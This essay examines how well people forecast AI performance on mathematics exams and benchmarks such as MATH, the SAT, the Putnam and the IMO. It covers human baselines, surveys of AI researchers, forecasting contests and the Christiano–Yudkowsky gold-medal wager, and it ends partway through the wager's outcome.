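The question in the title, about a high school exam, has a different answer. No neural network is known to have scored 70% on a complete school mathematics paper by the end of 2020 or 2021. The best result on MATH, whose problems are harder than a school exam's, was 6.9% in 2021, so a council could hardly have judged that result equally impressive. The 40 text-only GCSE questions are a closer case, but a council would have been bold to be 95% sure that a laboratory could score 70% on them when nobody had tried. The question would have been much easier to judge if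 the rules had named an exam board and required 70% of the marks on its next paper.

### The first pass on a real exam

Google's language model Minerva came close to the milestone in June 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports its scores on Poland's 2022 national mathematics exam, part of the Matura school-leaving certificate. The version with 62 billion parameters scored 57%, the same as the national average in 2021. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored 65%.

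GPT-4 was probably the first model to clearly pass. When OpenAI announced it in March 2023, the company reported a score of 700 on the mathematics section of the SAT, which is scored from 200 to 800. At the time, a 700 usually took about 50 correct answers out of 58, or about 85%, which is well above 70%. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 590.

So a network passed a real exam a little over two years after the start of 2021, or a little over one year after its end. Someone who required a complete paper taken under exam conditions could argue for a later date. Metaculus' question about the SAT specifies a "full" exam and a "credibly" good result, and the site still listed it as awaiting resolution after forecasting had closed.

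### A pass, the average candidate or an expert

A score of 70% has no special connection to human ability, and "human level" could mean at least three different things on the same exam.

The lowest standard is a pass. British employers and colleges usually treated a C as the pass grade at GCSE, and a C on the higher-tier papers of 2012 required only about a quarter of the marks. The 35% scored by DeepMind's network would have been a pass if the questions had been representative of those papers. Lagerros and Goldhaber's 70% was nearly three times the pass mark. A newspaper report in 2019 that AI had passed a school mathematics exam would have been as accurate as the reports that it had failed one.

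A second standard is the average candidate's score, which Minerva's larger version exceeded on the Polish exam. How much this means depends on who takes the exam. About 270,000 pupils a year take the Polish paper, a basic-level test they need for the Matura even if they never intend to study mathematics again. The pass mark is 30%. Many candidates want only to pass, and some are retaking the exam after failing. Pupils who need mathematics for their degree usually take a harder paper as well. The average score on India's JEE Main exam would be a higher standard, because the almost two million people who take it each year hope to study engineering.

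The same caution applies to percentiles. GPT-4's 700 put it at about the 89th percentile of people who take the SAT. Most of those people are thinking of going to college, so the same score would probably rank higher among all Americans of that age and lower among applicants to engineering courses. A human baseline is the score of a named group of people under stated conditions, so a percentile doesn't qualify as one unless its population is named.

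The third standard is an expert's score. The human scores usually cited for MATH come from six university students. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each student 20 problems and one hour to solve them without a calculator. A student who did not like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. One who was indifferent to it got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. A student with a perfect score on the AMC 10, an American school competition, and a winner of three IMO gold medals each got 18.

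These results have been very influential despite the small sample. Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 61% for the student who got 8, and of 70% to 97% for the medallist. The scores distinguish those two, but not the students who got 13, 14 and 15. They also don't show what a typical student would score, because the six were not chosen at random. Hendrycks and colleagues offered the figures only as a "rough but informative comparison".

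An expert could also score higher than 90%. The medallist's two errors were arithmetic slips, made while working by hand at an average of three minutes a problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in theory, given enough time. A system that scores 92% on MATH has therefore beaten one medallist who was working quickly, which is a weaker claim than beating human experts.

### How the conditions change the comparison

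The next table ranks people and AI systems together by their scores on MATH. The conditions differ in almost every row, and several of the systems would move above or below a person if the conditions changed.

| Person or system | Score on MATH | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2021 | 6.9% | One answer, no calculator |
| Minerva, 2022 | 33.6% | One answer, no calculator |
| Student who dislikes mathematics | 40% | 20 problems, one hour, by hand |
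| Minerva, 2022 | 50.3% | Most common of 64 answers, no calculator |
| Indifferent student | 65% | 20 problems, one hour, by hand |
| OpenAI model based on GPT-4, 2023 | 69.6% | Most common of many answers, no calculator |
| Two students who like mathematics | 70% and 75% | 20 problems, one hour, by hand |
| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | 84.3% | Ran its own programs, combined several answers |
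| AMC 10 and IMO prizewinners | 90% each | 20 problems, one hour, by hand |

#### Calculators and code

One set of forecasts about MATH ended on 30 June 2023, when the best accepted score was 69.6%. In August, a team reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a feature that lets the model write and run programs and read the results. The two scores led to an argument, in which a reader asked whether a score like the second would count in forecasts of this kind, since nothing in the text of the Metaculus question excluded it.

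One of the creators of MATH replied that it should not. In early 2022, they had ruled out calculators in a comment on Metaculus' question about the best score by 2025, but they conceded that the other question might lack the restriction. They gave two main reasons. The problems come largely from competitions that forbid calculators, and the six students had worked without them. Code also makes many problems much easier. In the AIME, for example, a program can often try all thousand possible answers.

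The creator of MATH argued that if models could use code, the benchmark would test only whether they can set up a simple script, and would lose nearly all its value as a test of problem solving. For example, to find the smallest positive whole number whose square ends in 444, a person has to reason about the last digits of squares, while a three-line program can square 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 38, whose square is 1,444.

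This is a good argument about what MATH was meant to measure, but a rule that could decide the result should not be left to a comment under the question. Forecasters who read only the question could reasonably have expected code to count. The right rule also depends on what people want to know. An employer cares about what a system can do with the tools it will have at work. Pupils can use a calculator on one of the two GCSE papers, and the creator of MATH had no objection to calculators on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, because many of the exams behind it allow them.

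The size of the effect is uncertain because the two systems differed in other ways. The team that scored 84.3% also had GPT-4 check its answers and combined several attempts at each problem. Similarly, Lewkowycz and colleagues did not think they could compare their scores directly with earlier ones from Drori and colleagues, because Drori's team had tested a model on only 90 of the MATH problems and had changed how the questions were written.

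#### Repeated attempts

Minerva's score on MATH rose from 33.6% with one attempt per problem to 50.3% when it made 64 attempts and submitted the most common answer. That took it from below the score of the student who dislikes mathematics to above it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the same method with 40 attempts raised its score from 58.8% to 78.5%, so whether the method was allowed would determine how a forecasting question with a 70% threshold resolved.

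Voting works because errors can be spread over many different answers, so the correct answer can get the most votes even when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model finds the correct answer in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. A vote over 64 attempts will then be right almost every time. Voting does harm if one mistake is especially common. If 20% of the attempts are right and 30% make the same error, the vote will usually choose the error.

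There is a good case for counting these scores, because the model submits only one answer and gets no outside help in choosing it. A student with time to spare can also work a problem twice and compare the results. Scores that count a problem as solved if any attempt was right are much harder to justify, unless the right attempt can be identified without the answer key, as a program could do for Lample and Charton's integrals.

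#### Diagrams, time and marking

Saxton and colleagues left out questions with diagrams, which pupils lose marks for skipping, so the network's 35% is not a score on a complete exam. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the geometry problems in MATH but supplied the diagrams as drawing code, which a language model can read but which would confuse a pupil. Omitting images made less difference by 2023, when a version of GPT-4 that could not see them scored 690 on SAT mathematics, ten points less than the version that could.

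Time limits mattered more at the IMO. Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind's AI reaches milestone in International Mathematical Olympiad* that the company's AlphaProof system earned 28 points in 2024, one short of a gold medal, but did not finish within the time limit. DeepMind said some problems took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People had also translated the problems into a formal language for the system beforehand. For forecasters, the cost of the computing would be a more useful measure than hours, since a company can often shorten the time by adding computers.

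The way answers are marked can raise or lower a system's score. DeepMind's exact marking lowered its network's score, since a GCSE examiner would have accepted different ways of writing an answer and given part marks for sound working. The rules for MATH are looser. They treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, ignore spaces and allow a missing unit. Lewkowycz and colleagues used software to recognise equivalent answers, and gave full credit for a correct final answer even if the reasoning was poor. That is more generous than an examiner who requires working, and much more generous than the IMO, which gives marks for the proof.

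### Better human baselines

In 2025, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims that a model is better than people. They recommended planning human baselines as carefully as social science experiments, and published a checklist for doing so. The MATH baseline would meet some of the checklist's standards. Its time limit and ban on calculators are documented, but it tested only six people, all university students, on problems written for schoolchildren.

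Epoch AI made a more serious attempt with a contest in 2025. About 40 subject experts and strong mathematics undergraduates formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved about 19%, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%. But 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team, and by that measure the humans were well ahead.

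With 23 problems, the model's lead over the average team is less than one problem. The 35% is generous to the humans because it counts a problem as solved if any of eight teams got it right, which is like giving a model eight attempts and counting any correct answer. Although Epoch AI had stated its conditions clearly and recruited capable people, whether AI had reached human level on these problems still depended on which of the two human scores a forecaster chose beforehand.

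## What surveys of AI researchers predicted

The best-known forecasts of when AI will reach mathematical milestones come from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked when AI would reach 32 milestones. One was matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a yearly six-hour contest of 12 proof problems for North American undergraduates. This human baseline is clearer than most, because the organisers publish the top score. Another team ran a similar survey in late 2019, and AI Impacts, Grace's research group, repeated the original in 2022 and 2023.

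### How the surveys work

The researchers surveyed had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey also covered four other venues, and participants received $50 each.

| Survey | People who answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | 524, of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | 20% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |

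Each respondent saw only a few of the milestones. The Putnam forecast in 2016 came from 45 people, and each task in 2023 had about 250 answers. The surveys asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Lagerros and Goldhaber's rule about what a laboratory could build is similar, but a council applies it.

Half of the researchers gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each set of three points. This kind of curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and two parameters set its shape and its timescale. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance of success within t years on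 person i's curve, the combined forecast for n people is the average

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the median date is the point where F(t) reaches 50%.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined the 2019 answers differently. They took the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their timescale parameters, and drew one curve from those two numbers. Suppose three people each think a task has a constant chance of success every year, with 50% dates 5, 10 and 60 years away. Averaging their curves gives a median of about 12 years and a 90% chance only after about 104 years. Zhang and colleagues' method gives 10 years and 33 years. The medians are similar, but the person who gave 60 years makes the averaged curve reach 90% much later.

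Neither method can represent the belief that a task will never be feasible, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%. In 2023, the survey team recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years.

The wording of the question can matter more than the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally. A single median year implies much more precision than these answers justify, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead.

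A low response rate is a problem if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America, so the mix of respondents could easily change the result. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias in 2023. But researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and some of them would have known about unreleased systems.

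### The Putnam

In 2016, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would match the best Putnam entrants within 33.8 years, or by about 2050. Of the 32 milestones, only proving theorems fit for top journals had a longer forecast, at 43.4 years. The next table shows how the median dates changed. The 2022 dates come from Scott Alexander's article *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine *Asterisk*.

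| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | not asked | not asked | 2050 |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because Alexander used the median individual answer and the other columns use the combined curve. This probably explains why the predicted date for publishable theorems seems eight years later in 2023 than in 2022. When Grace and colleagues compared answers to the same form of the question, they found almost no change.

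AI reached the Putnam milestone in December 2025. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how an official proctor sent the company the problems after each session began. Axiom's system, AxiomProver, solved all 12 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* lists the best human score as 110 out of 120.

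AxiomProver solved only 8 of the problems within the exam time, which would be worth 80 points, and took up to a few days over the other 4. The survey set no time limit, though a strict judge could say that the system did not match the best students under their conditions. Much of the delay came from the formal language. One proof took 518 minutes and ran to 2,054 lines, although Axiom's mathematicians had the same idea and could sketch it in a couple of paragraphs. The system took five hours to solve another problem that nearly all of those mathematicians failed to solve. Project Numina also solved all 12 with a system built on general-purpose models, so the result did not depend on a model trained specially for proofs.

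The 2016 forecast was therefore off by about 24 years. It was also overconfident, since the median researcher who gave years put the chance of success by 2031 at only 10%. The 2022 forecast of 2027 was off by at most two years. The 2026 contest, in early December, is very unlikely to change these conclusions because AI systems now work on much harder problems.

### Theorems and famous problems

The theorem milestone requires AI to come up with publishable theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously". In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, *Scientific American*). In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-written solutions to problems from many areas of mathematics (Palazzolo, *How OpenAI Beat Math*).

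AI can thus prove many new results about 19 years earlier than researchers predicted in 2023. It is less clear whether it has reached the whole milestone, because solving a known problem is different from thinking of a theorem worth proving. Someone who takes the milestone's wording literally could still want better evidence that AI can think of such theorems.

It is similarly hard to judge whether the milestone for famous problems has been met. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. A version in Lean passed its checks in under 48 hours, according to the AI news page *Math* on AIAIAI.FYI. Researchers had expected such a result to take 27 years, and it took three. But the milestone required a solution "without more input from humans", so whether it was met depends on how much Alpöge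 contributed. It also depends on whether a laboratory could now do the same without a mathematician's help, since the solution only had to be feasible.

The 2016 forecast for publishable theorems was less overconfident than the one for the Putnam, even though its median was later. The median researcher gave theorems a 10% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance only by 2106. Such a wide range is not much use for planning, but it gave some probability to what happened. The two forecasts were also not very consistent, since researchers gave publishable theorems a 10% chance five years earlier than success in the Putnam, a student contest. Different people answered the two questions, and probably none of them compared the two.

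### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In a first check of the 2016 survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by early 2023, with 90% confidence that the true number was between 7 and 15. It estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have received for giving every milestone a 50% chance. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the researchers seem to have judged the overall speed of progress well.

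A score of 0.21 is not very impressive. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the proportion that AI actually reached, would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, which is also about 0.21. Nobody could have known that proportion in 2016, but the comparison shows how little the researchers gained by giving different milestones different chances. They did have some idea of which milestones would come first, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Rethink Priorities randomly shuffled the dates among the milestones. The scoring was slightly unfair to the researchers because it rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90% instead of reading them off a curve.

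Alexander's own table marks 11 milestones as reached, the same 10 and one more. The judges had disagreed about several others along the way, for four main reasons:

- The survey asked what was feasible, but Rethink Priorities counted only what somebody had publicly done. Angry Birds, which few people were trying to master, therefore counted as a failure, although the researchers had thought success within six years very probable.
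- Some milestones did not name the human baseline clearly. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professional StarCraft II players but not reliably the very best, and it did not work from a video of the screen, as the milestone required. Rethink Priorities first counted this milestone as reached and changed its mind after Alexander objected.
- The rules about what a system may be "given" were ambiguous. This was part of the disagreement over the Python milestone, because language models had seen many sorting programs in training.
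- Evidence was sometimes thin. For the milestone of a high school history essay that earns high marks, Rethink Priorities found a teacher who had given two of ChatGPT's essays 9 out of 20 or less. Alexander counted the milestone as reached in 2023.

These disputes affect a few milestones in each direction and don't change the general result. The 2022 survey is a much stronger reason to doubt the researchers' foresight.

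### The same waits six years later

Alexander at first found the accuracy of the 2016 answers "mind-boggling", especially the correct prediction that AI would write good school essays in 2023. Then he compared them with the answers from 2022. By his count, AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected, and none later. AI had already reached some of the nine before that survey. For example, the AI Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted that AI wouldn't be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

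Researchers did no better on milestones that were only months away than on ones AI had already reached, where they might have suspected a trick question. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that the median predictions had put 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years away. The order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

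Alexander suggests that people pick a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the year. A task that sounds moderately hard gets five to ten years in both 2016 and 2022. The 2016 answers may have looked good because those waits happened to end just as language models improved. The data partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date became three years later, half the shift that constant waits would produce. The journal version of the 2023 survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also found that 15 of 18 comparable predictions were later than in 2016.

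The two mathematical milestones were the greatest exceptions. By Alexander's figures, the predicted date moved 24 years earlier for the Putnam and 29 years earlier for publishable theorems. Here the researchers do seem to have changed their minds, and in the right direction. Google announced Minerva in June 2022, the month the survey opened, which may have influenced some of them. Part of the change could also be due to chance, because so few people answered these questions in 2016.

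### Rating an adult numeracy test

A forecaster can also go through a test question by question. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* describes experts doing this with the organisation's international test of adult skills. Eleven computer scientists judged in 2016 whether AI could answer each numeracy question. Fifteen experts, including six from the first group, did the same in 2021. A question counted as solvable if most of the experts who gave a definite opinion said yes.

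The share of questions that experts thought AI could solve fell by 14 percentage points between 2016 and 2021, and by 35 points among the hardest questions. The main reason seems to be that the 2021 instructions told experts to consider a single system for the whole test. Some took this to mean a system that could handle varied problems as flexibly as a person, while others imagined one built for the test. Vasile Rus, who rated AI in both years, lowered his estimate from 70% of the questions to 2% and attributed the drop to the instructions. Other experts raised their estimates. Ken Forbus went from 51% to 98%, and Ernest Davis, the critic of Lample and Charton's integration system, went from 19% to 48%.

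The experts also predicted AI's performance in 2026. In 2016, only Davis, Forbus and Art Graesser made predictions, and the majority view among them was that AI would solve 86% of the questions at the second-highest level of difficulty and 40% of the hardest. They had been the most sceptical of the 11 about AI's current ability. In 2021, the first 11 experts predicted by majority vote that AI would score 100% on the whole test, and so did the four specialists in mathematical reasoning who joined later. A vote of six to five on every question would also give 100%, so the figure does not mean that everyone was certain.

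The 2021 prediction looks right or nearly right. The test consists of practical problems for ordinary adults, and its mathematics is far easier than the competition problems in MATH, on which the best system had a nearly perfect score by the start of 2025. Any remaining errors would more likely come from misreading a chart or picture than from the calculation. The 2016 prediction of 40% on the hardest questions was much too low. In 2021 the experts disagreed about what AI could already do, but in effect they nearly all agreed about what it would do five years later, probably because even a system that met a very demanding definition seemed achievable by then.

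## How forecasting contests and crowds did

The machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys answered once, and any payment they received didn't depend on accuracy. Forecasting contests and websites let people revise their answers as news comes in, and reward accuracy with money or a public score. Most of their forecasts about mathematics tests come from Hypermind, a company that puts clients' questions to a panel of forecasters, and Metaculus, where anyone can take part.

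### How forecasters enter their numbers and get paid

Hypermind's *Usage & Benefits* describes a prediction market with hundreds of vetted forecasters, and contests that the company helps clients design. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose research group had helped create MATH, commissioned one of these contests. Forecasters predicted the state of the art on MATH and three other benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In two more questions, they predicted how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. Each of the six questions had $5,000 in prizes over the four years. Total prizes rose from $3,000 in the first year to $12,000 in the last, so the whole panel was competing for roughly $500 when predicting how well AI would do on MATH ten months later.

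Hypermind typically pays forecasters by a proper scoring rule, so they should do best by entering what they believe. But they also compete for a fixed prize pool, so anyone who explains a good argument helps rivals win the money. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, found very little discussion on the question pages.

Metaculus rewards forecasters mostly with points and public track records, and its users often argue about a question in the comments below it. The site combines their forecasts into one using an unpublished formula. It also runs some tournaments with prizes. Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind $121,124 to work with Metaculus on an AI tournament, which produced the 111 questions from 2019.

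Forecasts of distant events are hard to reward. Each round of Metaculus' tournament included questions, usually running for more than two years, that would resolve only after the prizes were awarded. Play-money markets have a similar problem. One person thought an early price on an IMO question was far too high and bet against it, but disliked tying up the stake for years.

A crowd's forecast can also leave out what a laboratory already knows, because the best-informed people may have to abstain. One participant in the Hypermind contest and a later tournament skipped the questions on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did. A reader objected that prediction markets should welcome inside information. Another replied that employees and early testers have promised to keep it secret, which seems right.

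Hypermind's contest had a more technical flaw. Forecasters entered a probability distribution for each score, but the website limited the distribution's standard deviation (how spread out it is), and the limit differed between questions for no obvious reason. The website also didn't let forecasters combine several curves into one distribution, which Metaculus allows.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of ordinary progress, with scores in a bell curve around 12% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The forecaster sees a 10% chance of a breakthrough, with scores around 45% and a standard deviation of 10. The chance of a score of at least 50.3% is then about

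0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03.

If the website accepts only a single bell curve with a standard deviation of at most 5, the forecaster might centre it on the average of the two cases, which is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 45 = 15.3. Even with a standard deviation of 5, a score of 50.3% is then seven standard deviations away, which gives it a probability of about one in a trillion. The recorded forecast therefore makes a breakthrough look impossible, although the forecaster only thought it unlikely.

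### Four years of forecasts for MATH

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high, and was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. Lifland also expected slower progress than the crowd.

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved, Google announced that Minerva had scored 50.3%. That was almost the score the crowd had forecast for 2025. The table shows how the crowd did on all four benchmarks.

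| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. This was partly bad luck with timing, since the forecast for 2022 would have looked much better if Google had published its result a day later. But AI would have been just as capable, and the forecast for 2025 would still have been much too low.

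The website's limits don't explain the miss on MATH either. Lifland was 90% confident that his 95th percentile would have been below 50.3% even if he could have drawn any curve he liked. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members used a tool without such limits to predict the score for 2026. A score of 50.3% was at about their 75th percentile, so they thought AI had only about a one-in-four chance of doing better than that four years later.

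Forecasters had some reason to expect a jump in MATH scores. Few teams had seriously tried the benchmark, and scores had jumped on at least one other. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. This justified a much wider distribution for MATH, though it didn't make 50% the most likely result.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the crowd. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But he had no recorded forecasts from researchers to compare, and casual remarks are weak evidence of what people would predict after careful thought.

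#### The second attempt

In July 2022, Steinhardt (2022) published his own forecast for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, after an hour-long exercise with his research group. The group listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as training it on more data or finding a better way to choose among its answers. They thought a large organisation would probably gain about 21 points if it tried.

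They also estimated the chance that almost nothing would happen. Laboratories had published about 1.7 leading language models a year. If such papers arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is

e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%.

Steinhardt guessed that there would be 1.1 major papers a year specifically on mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none in a year. The chance of neither kind would be about 6% if the two were independent. He doubled this to 12% because slow years for the two would probably coincide, and because a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

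After also considering the trend in scores, he set his median at 71%, then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. His 10th percentile was 55% and his 90th was 90%. Hypermind's median was 64.1%.

The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. All three medians were within six points of it, although Steinhardt's and Metaculus' were not independent. Steinhardt also judged any unclear cases on the question he was forecasting, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy". One choice affected the result, because the team that scored 69.6% had also reached about 80% by training a second model to choose among answers, but that score did not count because the team had used data that the rules excluded. It would still have been comfortably within Steinhardt's range.

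Hypermind did badly again on MMLU. Its median for June 2023 was 72.5%, but Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already do better than that. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%. It scored 54.9% on science and mathematics, which made up 19 of the 57 subjects, while Minerva scored 75.0% on them. Using each model where it was stronger would give

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%.

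The actual result was far outside Hypermind's distribution. Hypermind's forecasters do well on other subjects. In July 2026, the company reported that its markets had favoured the correct answer to more than five out of six yes-or-no questions. Skill with elections and economics may not help much with AI benchmarks, or perhaps few of the best forecasters thought the prizes were worth the effort.

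#### How late information improves a forecast

In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd expected the best score on MATH to be 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and Steinhardt's post. The best score had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, so the second forecast was at least 6.8 points too low.

The 94.8% score also resolved the older Metaculus question about MATH by 2025. The final forecast of 95% was much closer than the 88%, but by then people only had to know the current record. The 88% is much more useful for judging how well people can forecast.

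### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters with specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes its design. From June to October, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

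The participants predicted the best MATH score in 2024 and 2030. The typical first-round forecast was made in July, when Minerva's result was only days or weeks old. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what AI had already scored. Some superforecasters had probably not heard of Minerva. The AI experts' forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they knew about it.

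The superforecasters' final forecasts, typically made in October, were higher than their earlier ones but still below those of the experts, whose median was then 80% and whose 95th percentile was 95%. One participant had cited the Hypermind crowd's forecast of 12.7% as a warning not to underestimate progress again. New evidence clearly changed people's minds about MATH, but arguments about larger questions did not have the same effect. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more worried than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

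By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The result on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
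| A gold-medal score at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. The table is therefore better evidence of one large mistake about language models than of four separate mistakes. Both the superforecasters and the experts made this mistake, but the experts were less confident. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities, as if the results were independent, gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. The same calculation for the experts gives about one in 500.

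The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the recent trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that changed slowly. But predicting no change would have worked very badly for scores on the MATH benchmark. Caution that works well in forecasts about nuclear weapons may have made superforecasters less accurate about AI.

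The tournament also tested a hope Dafoe had expressed in 2018, that success on near-term questions would be informative about distant ones. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy so far and found no significant relationship between accuracy and beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100. People with very different views of the long-term danger had done about equally well, so the 38 results so far can't be used to decide whose views to trust.

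### The wager on an Olympiad gold medal

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on the risks of advanced AI, debated how suddenly AI would improve. Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They looked for a near-term event on which they disagreed and settled on the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At the time, Metaculus users put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8%, and their median date was 2039.

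In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win a gold medal at one of the next four International Mathematical Olympiads. A silver or bronze medal would not count. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

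The stakes were not money but credibility. Suppose an observer initially gives the two men equal weight. When an event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave it. A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by

0.16 / 0.08 = 2,

which is one bit of information, since log₂ 2 = 1. If no AI won gold, the comparison would favour Christiano by

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10,

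or about an eighth of a bit. The terms look lopsided, but each man could expect to gain. By Yudkowsky's estimate, he had a 16% chance of winning a whole bit and an 84% chance of losing an eighth. Christiano later accepted that observers might reasonably change their minds by much less, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

#### Why gold might be easier than it sounds

Christiano had started with a lower estimate and raised it after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems. Some problems that are hard for people, such as geometry and certain inequalities, also suit machines. An AI could also get lucky in one of the four contests.

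A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar competition thought Christiano still underestimated this effect. In 2015, for example, five of the six problems were of types that a specialised system might solve by brute force or fairly simple methods, so it could have scored 35 points even with no chance of solving the sixth. Christiano agreed with the general point but thought most years would have too many problems that such a system could not solve.

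#### What happened

Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of a gold medal in 2024, but they took much longer than the time limit allowed. A reader noted in the discussion of *AI achieves silver medal standard* that they solved the geometry problem in only 19 seconds. A play-money market on the wager was then priced at about 69%, though no AI system had yet won gold.

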